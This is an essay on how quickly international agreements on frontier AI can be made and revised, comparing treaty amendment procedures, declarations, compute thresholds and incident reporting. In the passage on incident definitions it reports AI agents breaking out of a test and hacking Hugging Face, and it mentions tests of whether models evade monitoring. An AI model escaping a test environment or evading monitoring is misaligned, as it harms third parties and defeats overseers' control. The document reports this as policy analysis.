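IMO says that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. One set that governments adopted on 20 May 2004 entered into force on 1 July 2006, just over 25 months later, according to *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life*, an entry in the i-law legal database. Amendments from May 2016 did not take effect until January 2020, because IMO now groups most SOLAS changes on a four-year cycle so that shipbuilders can plan for them.

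This is good evidence that the acceptance rule matters, because the organisation and the subject stayed the same. Amendments to IMO's own founding convention still need acceptance by two thirds of its members, followed by a 12-month wait. Governments adopted an amendment about one of IMO's committees in November 1991, and it entered into force in December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*.

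The Montreal Protocol is a still closer comparison because it has a fast route and a slow one for making changes. Under Article 2(9), the parties can adopt "adjustments", which change the limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers. If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by two thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes Article 2(9)(d), which makes the decision binding on all parties six months after the UN notifies them, unless the decision sets another date. Adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

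At a meeting in London on 29 June 1990, the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments, which sped up existing cuts, entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added chemicals and a fund for developing countries, entered into force on 10 August 1992, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The adjustments took a little over eight months to enter into force, and the amendment took more than 25.

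The two texts differed in content, so the acceptance rule may not explain all of the 17-month gap. But the amendment needed only 20 ratifications, and the governments concerned had already approved it in London. Collecting those ratifications took most of the extra time.

Adjustments still take this long because the six months run from the UN's notice, not from the vote. The parties adopted another set in Quito between 5 and 9 November 2018. The UN sent its notice on 21 December, and the changes took effect on 21 June 2019, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, Adoption of Adjustments* (2018).

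Other treaties let a state opt out of a change to an annex. The International Whaling Commission can amend its catch limits by a three-quarters vote, and an amendment takes effect after 90 days, or later if a member objects. In July 1982 it set the limits for commercial whaling to zero. The change took effect in February 1983 for every member except Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union, which had objected.

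| Type of change | Vote | Wait after the vote | States bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| New protocol | Two thirds at a conference, unless negotiators choose another rule | Until enough states ratify | Those that ratify |
| Whaling catch limits | Three quarters | 90 days from notice, longer after an objection | All except objectors |
| SOLAS technical rules | Two thirds | At least 18 months | All except objectors |
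| Montreal adjustments | Consensus, or two thirds with both majorities | Six months from notice | All |

Laurens and colleagues found that treaties with clauses on amendments or additions changed at about twice the rate of those without. For amendments alone, the rate was five times as high. The treaty with the most changes was MARPOL, IMO's convention on pollution from ships, which also uses tacit acceptance. The clauses may not be the cause, because negotiators are more likely to include them when they expect a subject to change. The study also did not measure how long each change took to enter into force.

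### One change by five routes

Suppose the forty governments have a treaty on warning one another of AI accidents, and an annex lists the accidents they must report. They want to add one kind of accident to the list, and they need six months to agree on the wording whichever route they use.

An ordinary amendment might need acceptance by two thirds of the parties, or 27, and then a wait of three months. Korula found that European governments took an average of about four years to bring environmental treaties into force for themselves. If governments accept the amendment at a steady rate that gives the same average, the time until 27 have done so is roughly:

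t = −4 × ln(1 − 27/40) ≈ 4.5 years

With a threshold of ten acceptances, the same formula gives about 14 months. The table adds the waiting periods, on the assumption that the notice for an adjustment takes six weeks, as it did in 2018.

| Route | Months after adoption | Months including the talks | Who the change covers at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment, 27 acceptances | 57 | 63 | 27 governments |
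| Ordinary amendment, 10 acceptances | 17 | 23 | 10 governments |
| Tacit acceptance on SOLAS terms | 18 | 24 | At least 27 governments |
| Adjustment on Montreal terms | 7.5 | 13.5 | All 40 governments |
| New declaration | 0 | 6 | Those that endorse it, without a legal duty |

Four and a half years is not an extreme estimate for winning acceptance from two thirds of a treaty's parties. In 1995 governments adopted an amendment enlarging the committee that oversees the Convention on the Rights of the Child from ten members to 18, and it took until November 2002 for two thirds of the parties to accept it.

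A low threshold makes an ordinary amendment about as fast as tacit acceptance, but it leaves 30 governments using the old list. An amendment that takes effect by tacit acceptance binds at least 27 governments, because it fails if 14 or more object.

The declaration is fastest, but its lead is smaller in practice than in the table because governments use the waiting period of a treaty change to prepare. If their ministries need six months to start reporting the new kind of accident, the declaration has its first practical effect after 12 months, compared with 13.5 for the adjustment. The declaration also depends on every government endorsing the new text, and the AI summits have shown that the list of endorsers can change each time.

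### Why governments do not always accept these clauses

According to the UN handbook, states are generally reluctant to be bound by amendments they haven't approved, so most treaties let each party decide whether to accept one. This can leave the parties to one treaty under different rules. When the children's rights amendment took effect, it formally bound only the states that had accepted it, so the committee should have had 18 members for those states and ten for the rest. The parties avoided this by treating the amendment as binding on everyone. Two governments with different lists of reportable accidents could not solve the problem so easily.

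Opt-outs reassure governments but can exempt the ones whose behaviour matters most. Norway still hunts whales commercially under its 1982 objection. A consensus rule protects reluctant states by letting them block a change for everyone. Under the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals, the parties can add a chemical to the main list without new ratification and choose when the listing takes effect, but only if nobody objects. A few governments have repeatedly used this rule since 2006 to keep chrysotile asbestos off the list.

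The fast procedures are also narrow. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten a limit by adjustment but cannot add a chemical that way. The Rotterdam Convention restricts its annexes to procedural, scientific, technical and administrative matters. On similar terms, the forty governments could add a kind of accident to their annex but would need an amendment or a protocol to admit inspectors. The CTBT also has a quick procedure, which lets the parties make a technical change if none of them objects within 90 days, but they can use it only once the treaty is in force.

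None of these clauses shortens the negotiation of the first text, and they may lengthen it. A government that could be outvoted later has a reason to fight over the voting rule now, and Fearon's argument implies that it will hold out longer if it expects the rule to last. Under the original Montreal Protocol, the majority for an adjustment had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured rich countries. Developing countries obtained the present double majority through the London amendment of 1990, because the voting rule could not be changed by the faster adjustment procedure.

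## Does quick soft law suit a technology that moves as fast as frontier AI?

Well-designed amendment clauses can bring a treaty change into effect in a year or two. That is quick for a treaty on shipping or the ozone layer, but frontier AI can change a great deal in a year. People who favour non-binding texts for AI often give this mismatch as their main reason.

### How far AI moves during a negotiation

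METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, tracks progress by "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held for t months, the horizon would grow by a factor of:

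2^(t / 3.6)

For a six-month negotiation, the exponent is 1.67 and the factor is about 3. In October 2026, the Council of Europe's AI treaty was still pending 29 months after its adoption. For a 29-month period, the exponent is 8.06 and the factor is about 270. The last column of the table uses a slower rate of one doubling every seven months, close to the trend from 2019 to 2025.

| Process | Months | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
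|---|---|---|---|
| A short negotiation | 6 | 3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| OECD recommendation, from expert group to adoption | 12 | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| UNESCO recommendation, from mandate to adoption | 24 | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| AI treaty, from adoption to October 2026 | 29 | 270-fold | 18-fold |

These figures illustrate a rate and are not a forecast. The longest horizon METR reported in November 2026 was about 27 hours. Multiplying it by 270 gives about 7,200 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work, by April 2029. Small errors in the rate also compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a doubling time 10 per cent longer or shorter would change the 270-fold growth to 160-fold or almost 500-fold.

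The rate itself may change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a separate METR study, which found that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Even specialists find the near future hard to judge. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March this forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure, from a harder set of tasks, was close to her original guess.

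METR's tasks are also easier to score than most work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models still do worse where success depends on judgment, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

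The speed of AI progress matters to a negotiator if the draft depends on something that will have changed by the time it takes effect. A model that can do tasks 270 times as long does not need 270 times as many rules. The table suggests that non-binding texts can also be overtaken by change. UNESCO's recommendation took 24 months to adopt, not much less than the AI treaty has so far spent waiting for ratifications.

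### The argument that law lags behind technology

The American law professor Gary Marchant has written for years about "the pacing problem", which he set out in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Legislators write rules for the technology they can see at the time, so the rules fit less well as the technology changes. Meanwhile, legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower at updating them.

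Marchant's later work on AI recommends soft law as a partial remedy. A professional body or a group of companies can issue a code of conduct without waiting for a legislature, try it out, and replace it if it works badly. Marchant accepts that nobody can directly enforce such a code, and has looked for indirect ways to enforce it, such as insurers or funders requiring compliance.

This argument applies only partly to governments. Much of the soft law Marchant has in mind comes from organisations that can change their own texts when they like, whereas forty governments have to negotiate any change with one another, even to a non-binding text.

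Oona Hathaway, one of the three scholars behind the large American collection of non-binding agreements, suggests in the lecture slides *Nonbinding International Agreements* that areas with fast-moving technology "may be better suited to nonbinding agreements". The slides give no data for this. Like Lipson, Hathaway lists speed and flexibility among the reasons for choosing a non-binding text, and adds that states may take more risks in one they regard as a starting point.

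The best argument for starting with something provisional is that governments don't yet know which rules will work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier AI law, calls this an evidence dilemma, since acting early may entrench ineffective policies while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California responded with a law requiring companies to disclose how they manage risks, so that later rules can draw on better evidence.

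That example also supports binding law, because California used it to collect the evidence. Governments can leave what they regulate open to revision while firmly requiring companies to disclose information. A declaration is easy to revise, but it does not oblige companies to disclose anything.

### A text written quickly can still grow old

A rule is only as up to date as the information its drafters had. Suppose they fix their view of the technology when talks begin, the text takes effect L months later, and governments replace it every R months. On the day it takes effect, the information in it is L months old. Just before its replacement, that information is L + R months old. The average over the life of the text is therefore:

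average age = L + R/2

The next table applies this to two declarations and two treaty annexes. It uses six months for talks in every case and adds the waiting periods for the quick treaty procedures described earlier. The 54-month interval is the time the OECD took to first change its AI recommendation.

| Text | L | R | Average age of its information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, revised every year | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
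| Treaty annex, adjusted every year on Montreal Protocol terms | 13.5 months | 12 months | 19.5 months |
| Declaration, revised at the OECD's first interval | 6 months | 54 months | 33 months |
| Treaty annex, changed every two years by tacit acceptance | 24 months | 24 months | 36 months |

A declaration is more current than a treaty annex if governments revise both equally often. But if they leave the declaration unrevised for more than 27 months, it becomes less current than an annex they adjust every year. Governments have not shown that they will revise declarations that often, and the OECD's is the only one of the main AI texts they have formally revised.

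The comparison makes the annex look slightly better than it is, since the parties to the Montreal Protocol meet every year but adjust its limits only at some of those meetings. Both declarations and treaties need a fixed date for revision and someone responsible for preparing the revision, and governments can write these provisions into either.

The age of the information also matters more for precise rules than for general principles. The principle that "developers should manage the risks of their systems" means much the same four years after ministers adopt it, but a list of dangerous capabilities becomes outdated in that time. This holds for both treaties and declarations, so moving a precise rule from a treaty to a declaration does little to keep it current unless somebody then revises it.

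### What happened to the 10^26 threshold

The clearest example is thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers favor this measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, and because it can be used without first agreeing on how to measure danger. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk.

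On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A rule triggered at 10^26 would miss those models whether governments had put the number in a treaty, a statute or a summit declaration.

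The cause is progress in training methods. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability to a third every year. (The threefold rate is an assumption chosen to keep the sum simple.) After one year, another developer can reach that ability with 10^26 operations, and from then on the rule does not catch it. To keep its original reach, the threshold would have to fall along with the compute needed:

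threshold after t months = 10^26 / 3^(t/12)

The threshold should be about 5.8 × 10^25 after six months and about 7 × 10^24, a fourteenth of the original, after 29 months. By then it would also cover many more developers, including some whose models pose little risk, so governments would have to decide at each reduction whether the lower threshold was still worthwhile.

Compute thresholds still have some use after Kaplan's disclosure. Kaplan said "most", which allows for exceptions, and the company's strongest models may well have used more compute. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant called the news bad for proposed international agreements that rely on checking compute. Another replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, and guessed that matching one of Anthropic's largest models would still take about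 10^26 operations even with the newest methods. A threshold can also work as a crude filter for deciding which companies must report. Under SB 53, several duties fall on any company that has trained a model above the threshold, so releasing some smaller models does not exempt it.

The EU addresses the ageing problem within binding law. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold by tacit acceptance, meaning that the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has comparable capabilities or impact.

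Finding a better measure than compute has been difficult. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

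That omission matters a good deal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Kaplan also worried that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much of the development work AI is doing.

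Such a combination is harder to write into any text that governments must agree on. It needs people who can run and update the tests, and these people will need access to the companies. How quickly diplomats can adopt the first version is a small part of the problem.

### What different rules need

The case for a non-binding text is much stronger for some tasks than for others. The table sorts four tasks by how quickly their details go out of date and by what happens if one government breaks its word.

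| Task | How quickly details date | Harm if one government defects | Form that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Slowly | Small | Declaration |
| Incident reporting | The list of incidents dates quickly, the duty to warn slowly | Others lose warnings they can't get elsewhere | Declaration at first, then a short treaty with an annex |
| Technical standards | Very quickly | Usually small, since others can keep using the standard | Expert text with scheduled revisions |
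| Limits on development | Any number dates quickly | Large, because the defector may gain a lead | Treaty with inspections and a fast way to change the numbers |

Governments have already adopted several sets of shared AI principles without a treaty. A binding version of "AI should be safe" would take years to ratify and would not specify what anyone has to do.

Incident reporting is a harder case for soft law. Hathaway gives information sharing as an example of an agreement that does not require a binding commitment, because each side keeps sharing as long as the other does. That works for routine exchanges, but after a serious and embarrassing accident, a government has a reason to stay silent when a report matters most. The nuclear guidelines of 1985 did not lead the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours about Chernobyl.

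Defining an incident is also difficult, as California found within a year of passing SB 53. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state officials concluded that the hack did not meet the law's threshold for a mandatory report. As passed in 2025, the law counted loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it caused death or bodily injury. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August 2026 the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

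The forty governments that want to warn one another of AI accidents could easily make the same mistake. A broad duty to report "any serious loss of control over an AI system" would have covered the Hugging Face hack, but it would leave much to each government's judgment. A precise list would be easier to apply but would soon have gaps. The governments could put the broad duty in the main text and add a list of examples that experts update every few months. The broad duty would not go out of date in a treaty, and the examples could be non-binding guidance under it.

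Speed of revision matters most, and legal force least, for technical standards. A method for testing whether a model can evade monitoring may become obsolete once developers change how models reason. Experts can publish a new method within weeks, and companies that want to sell to one another have their own reasons to adopt it. Legal force does matter if a company gains by skipping the test. A treaty can then require testing to a recognised standard but leave the standard itself outside the treaty, so that experts can change it without asking the parties.

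Soft law is least suited to limits on AI development. A government that restricts its own companies gives up something valuable immediately, and gets nothing in return if a rival keeps developing. Hathaway notes that a state making a significant commitment up front may want a binding agreement, to make its partner more likely to do its part.

Kaplan's figures imply that cheating on a compute limit is harder to detect than many people had assumed. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion concluded that secret projects would be easier and that an agreed pause on AI development therefore could not last as long. If so, inspectors would have to look at smaller computing centres, which would give negotiators more to argue about. The difficulty of detecting cheating would thus make a binding limit slower to negotiate and a non-binding one unreliable.

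Companies have begun to offer a substitute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measures for the public: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff and to let them report incidents. Anthropic can do this without diplomacy, but it can also stop, and its promise does not bind competitors.

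### How treaty advocates hope to move quickly

People who want a binding AI treaty know that treaties take a long time. They usually argue that slow treaties have too many parties and try to settle too much in advance, and that governments could avoid both problems.

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed recent proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and recommended a treaty that would set a compute threshold and require close oversight of development above it. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise audits and could pause projects with unacceptable risks. The plan saves time by relying on institutes that several governments already have and on measures they could carry out immediately. It leaves much of the detail for experts to adapt as research advances.

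Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, want a much stricter agreement. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training, track AI chips and forbid some kinds of research. Starting with two powers would keep the first negotiation small, an approach for which the Partial Test Ban Treaty is an encouraging precedent.

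But that treaty needed no inspectors, whereas governments cannot yet check limits on AI training from a distance. Scher and colleagues therefore made verification central to their proposed agreement. They conceded that new development methods could make the agreement less effective and that the political will for it did not yet exist.

Both plans would probably be faster than the Council of Europe's process if governments wanted them. A small group of governments could agree to be bound by signature alone, or apply the treaty provisionally. These shortcuts don't help if a necessary government refuses to start negotiating. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A treaty on frontier AI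 without the United States would leave out most of the companies it was meant to limit.

Treaty advocates have a fair case against settling for declarations. An American refusal is as much an obstacle to a declaration with serious limits as it is to a treaty, and the United States refused to sign even the much milder text at the Paris summit. Drafting a treaty now could also save time later, even if nobody is ready to sign it, because governments will need a text if political conditions change suddenly, as they did after Chernobyl.

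### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". In the short text of the appeal, they called for an international agreement but did not specify a treaty.

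That gave governments a little over 15 months. Meeting such a deadline was possible, since the two Chernobyl conventions took less than half as long. But the IAEA's members had a draft and had set their own conference date, while the appeal's signatories had set a deadline for governments that had not accepted it and would face no penalty for missing it.

Governments were still far from such an agreement as the deadline approached. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). On 24 November, five weeks before the deadline, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI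 risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

Campaigners had become impatient with general appeals. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, welcomed what leaders had told the General Assembly about pacing and coordination, but Aguirre (2026) added in *Statement* that the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions.

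The missed deadline is weak evidence about treaties, because governments never got as far as deciding whether an agreement would be binding. They did not produce non-binding red lines either, though a declaration would have needed no ratification and several summits could have adopted one. Red lines limit what states and companies may do, and governments disagree over those limits before they reach any question of drafting.

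### Britain's Manchester Compact

The next attempt is likely to be British. On 22 September 2026 came reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global AI agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, described the pitch as Britain acting as an "honest broker". Burnham gave the details on 30 November. The aim is to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, built on four guardrails that the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists:

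- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham announced the compact without saying whether it would be binding. Its short timetable suggests a declaration, as does its name, since the UN's 2018 migration compact was non-binding. If leaders adopted it at the very end of 2027, about 13 months would have passed since the November announcement. Time horizons would grow about 12-fold over that period at METR's current rate, or three- to fourfold at the older rate of doubling every seven months.

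Most of the guardrails' wording could survive rapid change in AI, because they are principles and contain no numbers that could go out of date. The ones on incidents and independent checks would be worth having soon, even in voluntary form, because several companies have already promised something similar and governments could begin with them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and those details will need regular revision.

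Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first guardrail, human control. The institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Governments can endorse human control as a goal in a declaration. If they made it a legal duty, they would have to decide what a developer must do when it cannot show that it would keep control, and the obvious answer is to stop. The compact would then limit development, and governments would have to bargain over that limit.

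The G20 normally adopts its declarations by consensus, and both the United States and China are members. Largely regardless of legal form, Britain may get every signature for a text as general as the New Delhi Declaration, or fewer for one with more demanding commitments.

Britain will also seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, although members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A domestic law would bind companies in Britain without waiting for any other country. If the talks drag on, seeking a non-binding text for its speed will have delayed that law.
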